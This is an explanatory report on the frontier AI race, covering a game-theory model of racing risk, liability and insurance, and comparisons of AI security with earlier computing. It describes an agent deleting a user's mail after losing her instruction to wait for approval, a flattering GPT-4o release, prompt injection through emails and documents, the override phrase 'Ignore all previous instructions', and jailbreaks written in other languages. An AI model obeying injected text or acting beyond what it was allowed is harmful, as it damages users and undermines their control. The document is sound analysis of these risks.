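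In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

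Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed three days later, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can delay a release without an agreement, but not that every company would, or that they would wait long enough when a rival was about to overtake them.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, calling on Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. He also wanted a law making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait. The difference is consistent with competition limiting what a company can do alone, because Anthropic would lose far less of its lead under a rule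 that also bound its rivals.

OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence by setting levels that developers could pass only after proving that their safeguards work. It suggested measuring the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published its own figures. Before passing the first level, a developer would have to show that people could still monitor its models. OpenAI complained that it often had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

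David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to shut out small ones. He argued that a large developer can afford the fixed cost of audits, while the many firms that make small custom models cannot. This objection is fair for a law that covers everyone, but less so for one that covers only the most powerful models. Safety campaigners reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially open-weight ones, which anyone can download and alter.

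By early December, the September declarations had led to no new American law. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

### A model of the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) used a mathematical model to estimate how much faster developers would go when competing than under a common rule. The model's numbers are assumptions, many of them taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are useful for comparing incentives but do not measure the danger.

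In a hypothetical race, three identical companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It takes 18 months if each company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research. Computing power doubles every six months, and a company needs four times as much to progress twice as fast. Halving the capability research share to 25% therefore delays the finish by only about four months.

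In the model, danger comes from having a capable AI at all, which adds risk every month, and from each step to a stronger AI whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the danger at any later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. This assumption is essential because, if safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, going slower would only prolong the danger and make a catastrophe more likely.

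At full speed the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is none, each company keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. A company tries to maximise

(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for waiting) × (*B* + *p* × Π),

where *p* is its chance of winning the prize. The prize makes up half the industry's total value. Arriving early helps but does not guarantee victory: a company that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with one in three if all finish together.

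If one company waits another month, it loses 0.25% of its expected value because money that arrives later is worth less. It also falls behind, which reduces its chance of winning the prize by about 5% (from 33.3% to roughly 31.7%). The prize makes up half of its expected value, so the company loses another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%.

The delay makes all three companies safer, but the one that waits receives only a third of the benefit. If *V* is the whole benefit of a month's delay, the company waits only if

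⅓ × *V* > 2.75%, or *V* > 8.25%.

This is the rule for delaying a release again, with *s* equal to one third. Gan writes the same condition for any number of companies, *N*, as

*V* > *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *κ* is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early (7.5% per month) and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). The 8.25% then has three parts:

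- Discounting, or impatience for the money, contributes 0.25%.
- Harm to the other companies, which each company ignores, contributes 0.5%.
- The contest for the prize contributes 7.5%.

If one rule set the pace for all three companies, none would fall behind and the industry would count the whole benefit. A month's delay would then be worthwhile whenever *V* exceeded 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower. The next table shows what happens when Gan removes each incentive. (The 37 months follow from his formula for arrival dates.)

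| Situation | Benefit needed to justify a month's delay | Computing power spent on research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each company counts all the harm its research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

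Removing the contest while the companies still ignore the harm they cause one another lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. But if the companies already count all that harm, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the difference. Which incentive is removed first matters because the two multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the harm gives every private reason to hurry three times as much weight. The two shares average 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the ignored harm becomes the larger cause.

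One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is just over a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. This supports the argument in *Pacing the Frontier* and suggests that delays like Meta's help but cannot replace an agreement. The risk also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four.

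If companies published all their research immediately, the race would also slow to the pace set by the common rule, because no company could get ahead and each would share in all the danger it added. Gan admits that real companies publish late, keep some results private and have foreign rivals who would read whatever they published.

The model cannot prove that competition makes AI developers reckless. Gan assumed that companies would spend 50% of their computing power on research, then calculated how strong competition had to be to explain that share. If they spend that much for another reason, such as overconfidence about safety, competition may be weaker than he calculated. When the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no level of competition in the model produces a 50% research share, and surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for an AI catastrophe.

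The model leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the industry, so even its common rule doesn't account for most of the possible victims. Counting them would favor a stricter rule, but the model also leaves out what customers would gain from having better AI sooner, which would favor a looser one. The common rule almost stops research for nearly six years, which few governments would accept. If a rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

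### How strong the evidence of market failure is

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of the evidence, written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It concludes that market dynamics may leave companies with too little incentive to reduce risks, because many AI harms fall on third parties, arrive late or are difficult to trace. A developer that delays a release to run more tests risks losing customers to a less cautious one.

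The cautious wording is justified because the argument rests more on economic reasoning than on measurements of how competition has changed safety work. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well voluntary measures work over the long term. Their report came out in February 2026, before that summer's intrusions and pauses, which added examples of both failure and restraint but no reliable comparison.

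Other experts are more worried. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the following five years, then to reconsider their answers after reading one another's reasons. Competition between developers or countries was among the five most severe risks. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100bn in losses, if organisations carried on as before. Their average estimate was 10% or lower if organisations took practical precautions.

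These figures are opinions and don't measure how often such catastrophes happen. The same experts also identified an externality. They thought that AI's users and the general public were the most exposed to harm, and that developers, governments and standards bodies were the most responsible for preventing it.

### Who pays for the harm

Fines are one way to make developers bear more of the harm. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50bn could therefore have to pay up to €1.5bn, enough to affect its decisions. The money would go to public budgets, and victims would have to claim compensation under other laws.

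American fines are much smaller. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Even $3m is only about 1/27,000 of what Anthropic raised from its share offering. The law may still work through publicity, as breach notification laws do.

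The White House accord of 29 September 2026 carries no fines. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia promised to monitor their models' abilities, employ a team to check their controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord does not limit how fast companies may develop AI. In his model, raising every company's spending on safety from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, partly because the companies respond by racing faster. The model does not represent audits directly, so it cannot be used to judge how well they would work. Rivals who agree to slow down might break competition law, which is another reason companies ask the government to set the rule.

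Victims can sue under ordinary law, but Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear how well this will work. A claimant may struggle to trace the harm to a particular decision by the developer, especially if a second company built the product and a third used it. A developer also cannot pay more than it owns, and a catastrophe could cost far more.

Compulsory insurance might reduce this problem by making developers pay for the risk in advance. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can also act as private regulators by inspecting a company, charging it more if it takes risks, refusing to cover it or paying for safety research. A higher premium would affect managers immediately, whereas they may dismiss a catastrophe as too unlikely to plan for. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a financial interest in the idea, though he says his employer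 did not fund the research.

Sceptics answer that insurance can make companies less careful, since someone else pays for their accidents. Insurers have sometimes set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged clients to fill in checklists and hide information. Pricing is especially difficult for AI because there are no records of past catastrophes to base premiums on. A very large disaster may also bankrupt an insurer, and the public would still have to pay.

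Trout accepts that a broad requirement to buy ordinary insurance could do more harm than good. He prefers a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes and makes the few leading developers use a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to monitor their behaviour. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned, because the risk would stay with that developer. He doubts that such an insurer will appear unless governments require it.

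## How AI's speed and reach compare with earlier computing

Insurers have no data on the cost of past AI catastrophes, but the history of computing is a partial record of what happens when a useful but insecure technology spreads. How well that record applies to AI depends partly on AI's speed and reach. People who say that AI is moving faster than earlier technology may mean that more people use it, that its abilities grow more quickly or that attackers have sped up, and some of these claims have better evidence than others. Reach is how much harm one careless or malicious user can do.

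### How quickly people and firms took up AI

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after its launch. The internet took about ten years to reach a billion users after it opened to commercial use in 1995. The number of PCs in use reached a billion around 2008, 27 years after IBM launched its first one. This comparison favors AI, because ChatGPT's users already owned a phone or computer with an internet connection, whereas the simplest version of the first IBM PC cost over $1,500.

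Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) made a fairer comparison in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024, with questions modelled closely on those the government had asked about computers since 1984. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, 39% of respondents used generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports adoption rates of 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the PC after three, the earliest point that researchers could measure.

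The difference at work was much smaller. In 2024, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25% who used a computer for theirs in 1984, three years after the IBM PC appeared. The later journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raised the overall share to 45% and concluded that AI had spread faster than the PC at work too.

Many of these users did not use AI much. Bick and colleagues estimated that workers used it during 1% to 5% of all working hours, and that it saved about 1.4% of working time. Someone whose employer had bought an expensive computer in 1984 probably used it for a larger share of their working hours.

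Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. Bick and colleagues suggest that official figures for firms miss employees who bring in AI tools on their own. They quote the head of the cloud storage company Box, who saw employees sign up for his service in the early 2010s without telling their IT departments. This is a security problem because an employer cannot protect data in a tool it does not know about.

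*How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, reports another survey, in which only 4% of firms on balance expected to start using AI over the next three years. The Census share rose by about as much in eight months, so the forecast looks low, though the two surveys ask different questions. Bengio and colleagues report that adoption also varies widely between countries, from more than half the population in some to probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

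### How quickly AI's abilities grow

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that the model can complete on its own. In late 2025 the institute estimated that this time was doubling about every eight months. In 2026 it lowered the estimate to less than five months, and the newest models were ahead of even that trend.

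Small differences in doubling time soon add up. Over two years, a doubling time of eight months multiplies the length of task by

2^(24/8) = 8,

while a doubling time of five months multiplies it by

2^(24/5) ≈ 28.

For comparison, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for several decades. The two trends measure different things. A faster PC was no better at breaking into other computers until somebody wrote a program to do it, and Metasploit gained abilities only as people added exploits to it. But a new AI model can be better than its predecessor at thousands of tasks without anyone writing a program for each.

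The institute's figures do not measure danger directly. A task that takes an expert eight hours is not necessarily eight times as harmful as one that takes an hour. Laboratory tests also often lack the defenders who would notice an intruder in a real network.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) reports that Google's Big Sleep system had found 20 previously unknown flaws in open-source programs by August 2025. By February 2026 Anthropic had used one of its models to find more than 500 serious ones, and its next major model, Claude Mythos, found thousands. The security company AISLE found 12 in OpenSSL, which many websites use for the kind of encryption that Netscape introduced. Human experts had missed one of those flaws since 1998.

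### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

The Zero Day Clock, a website created by the security researcher Sergej Epp, tracks the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known exploitation. Its average fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026).

Google's security researchers measure the average time from the release of a patch to the first attack. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025, which means that attacks began on average a week before there was a patch.

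AI explains at most part of this fall. Most of the drop came between 2018 and 2024, when AI models were much weaker. Attackers who find a flaw themselves and use it secretly for months also pull the average down, with or without AI. Kutscher, an executive at Google's security firm Mandiant, did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

Another weakness of the Zero Day Clock is that it counts only flaws that attackers are already known to have exploited. For recently disclosed flaws, this leaves out attacks that will come later. Suppose that every year attackers exploit half of these flaws after ten days and the other half after 300 days. The true average is always 155 days, but the average for flaws disclosed in the past two months would be ten days, even though attackers have not become any faster.

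The security company VulnCheck reduces this problem by grouping flaws by when it first saw evidence of an attack, however old the flaw was. The table combines counts from its reports *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) and *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), which cover 884 flaws in 2025 and 495 in the first half of 2026.

| First known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
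| 1 to 31 days after publication | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication barely changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Within that month, fewer attacks came before the flaw became public and more came just after. Old flaws also made up a smaller share of the total. As a result, the median time to a known attack fell from 120 days to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

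Google found a similar shift towards attacks on flaws that were already public. It counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. It attributed most of the increase to attacks that followed disclosure (Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026)). Google's researchers thought attackers might be using AI to study patches and announcements. This is plausible, but the counts alone do not show which attackers used AI.

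The number of flaws disclosed each month also more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and Google saw attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed that year. Flaws found by AI do not seem unusually likely to be attacked. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) lists known attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

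A single flaw can still cause serious trouble. After an AI research agent discovered one in BeyondTrust's remote support software, a group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week. Attackers may not need to wait for disclosure. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who told his AI agents roughly what a secret flaw was about, and they found it before the public patch was available. Open-source projects often discuss a flaw privately while they prepare the patch, and a hint leaked during that time is now more dangerous.

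Owners have become faster at detecting intruders but still patch slowly. The median detection time reported by Mandiant fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. But *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released its patch, so many of today's owners would still patch too late to stop a worm that arrived after the same delay.

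### What a careless user can do

In 2001, a careless PC owner could leave a machine open to a worm, which then used it to attack other people. Someone who gives an AI agent access to mail, files and accounts can suffer serious damage without any attacker.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails she could delete, and told it to do nothing without her approval. It had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to summarise its earlier work to save space, and in doing so it lost her instruction. It began deleting her mail, and she could not stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was on.

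Yue later called this a beginner's mistake, but she knew far more about AI than most users do. A successful trial with a few emails gave her good reason to trust the agent but did not reveal the flaw. Ordinary users will find it even harder to judge how much access is safe. Developers also have a commercial reason to let agents act without asking, because an agent that stops for permission at every step saves little time. Microsoft faced a similar choice when it gave Windows users full control of their machines so that their programs would run smoothly.

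Agents can also obey the wrong person. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that a language model receives its developer's instructions and the user's text as one string, with no strict boundary between them. They compare this to older attacks in which a computer mistakes an intruder's data for a program and runs it. An agent that reads a stranger's email or summarises a document may therefore follow instructions hidden in the text. Word macros created a similar danger when a user opened a document.

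Thieves have already used victims' AI tools against them. Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, a program for stealing passwords and keys, which checked infected computers for AI tools and used them to run prepared instructions to search for configuration files. The software that connects agents to other programs is also often insecure. Help Net Security reports that Google counted more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, half of them in programs for building and coordinating agents. Attackers were known to have exploited only a handful of these flaws.

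### What a malicious user can do

Unskilled criminals could already rent ransomware and buy access to a victim's network. AI could help them with tasks for which nobody sells a ready-made tool. In the worst case, a beginner could use AI to make a biological weapon.

The best direct evidence on beginners comes from a laboratory trial in mid-2025. The research group Active Site randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and gave them tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the main tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

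This is reassuring, but those percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial also did not cover the stronger models of 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners trying to make biological weapons.

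The evidence that AI helps unskilled hackers is clearer. In February 2026 Amazon's security researchers described a Russian-speaking criminal, or small group, with limited technical skills who had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The targets had weak passwords and login pages open to the internet, as many of Mirai's victims did. AI let the attacker go after many badly protected networks without becoming an expert, but on meeting better defences the attacker generally moved on to an easier target.

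Skilled attackers benefit too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack roughly 30 targets. A government can already hire good hackers, so the main gain for such a group is probably that each hacker can attack more targets at once.

### What developers can take back

Anthropic ran Claude Code's model on its own computers, so it could see how customers used the model and close the accounts of those who misused it. A developer that hosts its model can also change it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. However, the developer must notice the problem and know how to stop it.

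Williams-King and colleagues doubt that developers know how to stop much of it. From September 2022 to July 2024, users could often bypass the instructions given to OpenAI's models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions". OpenAI could have released a fix at any time, but it had no general solution. Users also got past safety training by writing a request in another language or in a simple code.

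The reason, according to Williams-King and colleagues, is that developers usually train a model on huge amounts of text and teach it to refuse dangerous requests afterwards. They compare this with BGP, the internet's routing protocol, which was designed without security that engineers later tried to add. The comparison is good on this point, but a developer can retrain its own model without waiting for thousands of networks to agree, which should make AI easier to repair than BGP.

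Hosting also lets a developer give defenders access to a new model first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos in April 2026, offering it through Project Glasswing to companies and organisations that maintain important software. A VulnCheck researcher told Infosecurity Magazine that, so far, the most capable models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. But VulnCheck also warned of a growing gap between the flaws AI finds and those vendors patch.

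Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. They can publish a safer version, but a criminal can keep the old one, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. The main problem with ordinary software patches is that owners forget or delay installing them, whereas people who want to misuse a model will deliberately avoid the safer version. Open weights also help security, because outside researchers can examine the model closely and defenders can use it without sending their data to another company.

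The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model becomes good at finding flaws and its developer immediately gives defenders access, the defenders have perhaps 120 days before anyone can download something similar. At Moody's median patching time of 87 days, owners would fix more than half of the flaws by then, but many would remain. The four-month lag is an average over many abilities, so the lag for one dangerous skill could be shorter or longer. If developers of closed models pause, as some did in 2026, while open-weight developers continue, defenders will have less time.

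Many products also depend on the same few models, so a flaw in one model can affect every product built on it. Dan Geer described this monoculture problem in Windows. Using several models may protect customers less than expected, because some "universal" attacks, cited by Williams-King and colleagues, have worked on many different models. Companies also often connect to several models through the same gateway program. Attackers have exploited a flaw in one such gateway, LiteLLM, that let them take over the machine running it and steal the keys to its users' AI accounts.

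### Whether slow adoption will limit the danger

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. People first have to build useful products from a new model, and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories needed about 40 years to gain much from electricity, for example, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, tests and regulations slow adoption further.

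Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise the comparison with the PC because it counts a person who occasionally tries a free chatbot the same as one who paid for a computer. If they are right, society should have time to notice problems on a small scale and respond, as it eventually did with insecure software. The Census figures support them, because nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch more than three-quarters of American firms still reported not using AI.

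Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that many people adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, as doctors and lawyers already do when they ask chatbots for help. The survey by Bick and colleagues supports this point, since far more workers than firms reported using AI. But a doctor who asks a chatbot a question has not given it control of a hospital, so this kind of adoption weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less than it may seem.

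Crime is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Criminals do not need approval from a purchasing department or a regulator, and one attacker with a capable model can harm many people who have never used AI. Hospitals and small firms that adopt AI slowly may also be slow to use it for defence, which could make them more vulnerable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders too, as earlier automated bug-finding tools did. VulnCheck's figures for early 2026 are closer to their expectations than to the Zero Day Clock's, though evidence of attacks often appears long after a flaw is published.

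### Which history to learn from

Computing is only one possible guide to AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that none is a perfect match. Vermeer looks at how dangerous each technology was, how much it cost to enter the field, whether it had military uses and whether it involved physical assets that governments could control.

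Nuclear weapons need rare materials that inspectors can track, while knowledge and software are much harder to contain. Similar controls might work for AI that needs enormous numbers of specialized chips, but they will fail if people can run dangerous models on ordinary computers. Vermeer bases this warning on American limits on encryption exports, which did not keep strong products from determined users. In 2023 researchers linked flaws in radios used by police and other emergency services to the weak encryption that the limits left behind.

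In the 1970s, scientists in genetic engineering chose to stop certain experiments until they could agree on safety rules. The field was small, its members largely agreed about the dangers, and the pause was temporary. A public call in 2023 to pause the training of the most powerful AI models lacked such agreement, and developers ignored it. Vermeer wrote before the pauses of 2026, but he acknowledged that an incident that made the danger obvious might change the outcome.

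Vermeer suggests that the internet, where private groups set most of the standards, could be a model for AI that poses little risk. This advice is hard to follow because a developer who sorts AI systems into safe and dangerous ones at the start could misjudge the risk, as happened with the internet. Vermeer notes that the internet's early developers saw no overt danger to human safety or national security, and by the time the danger was clear, changing BGP had become very expensive. He calls this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easy to change before people understand its risks and hard to change afterwards. However, people have warned about AI's dangers from the beginning, which should make it easier to act early.

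Security experts learned from earlier computing not to rely on hiding how a system works. Secrecy does make an attacker's job harder, as *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) points out, but it leaves flaws in place and keeps outsiders from helping to find them. The usual procedure now is to report a flaw privately and then publish it, as with Project Zero's 90-day deadline.

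Hall and colleagues want AI developers to adopt similar procedures and to protect researchers who report problems. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the tests needed to find those problems, much as software companies once threatened people who found bugs. Hall and colleagues also want developers to state exactly what their safeguards do not cover. For example, a customer who knows that a model has not been tested against hidden instructions in email can decide not to let it read the company's mail.

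They admit that AI differs from ordinary software in ways that make openness harder. A software flaw usually affects the vendor and its customers, but a model that reveals private information from its training data also affects the people described in that data. Publishing how a developer measures good behaviour may also help others cheat the measure. Hall and colleagues mention a suggested comparison with biology, where researchers have been more cautious about publishing dangers because those dangers are hard to fix. A flaw in an open-weight model is closer to this case, since publishing it warns users but cannot fix the copies that criminals already have. For a hosted model, the ordinary practice of reporting a flaw first and publishing it after the fix works better.

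Hall and colleagues also think security researchers learned to slow down. After hurried designs failed, researchers spent more time defining what a system had to protect and testing it before anyone relied on it. They concluded that the delays were worthwhile and did not stifle innovation. This account fits cryptography better than cheap cameras, which manufacturers kept shipping with shared passwords for years after experts knew the practice was unsafe. It is also an interpretation of the field's history rather than a measurement, and Hall and colleagues acknowledge that security researchers never had to work at the pace of recent AI development.
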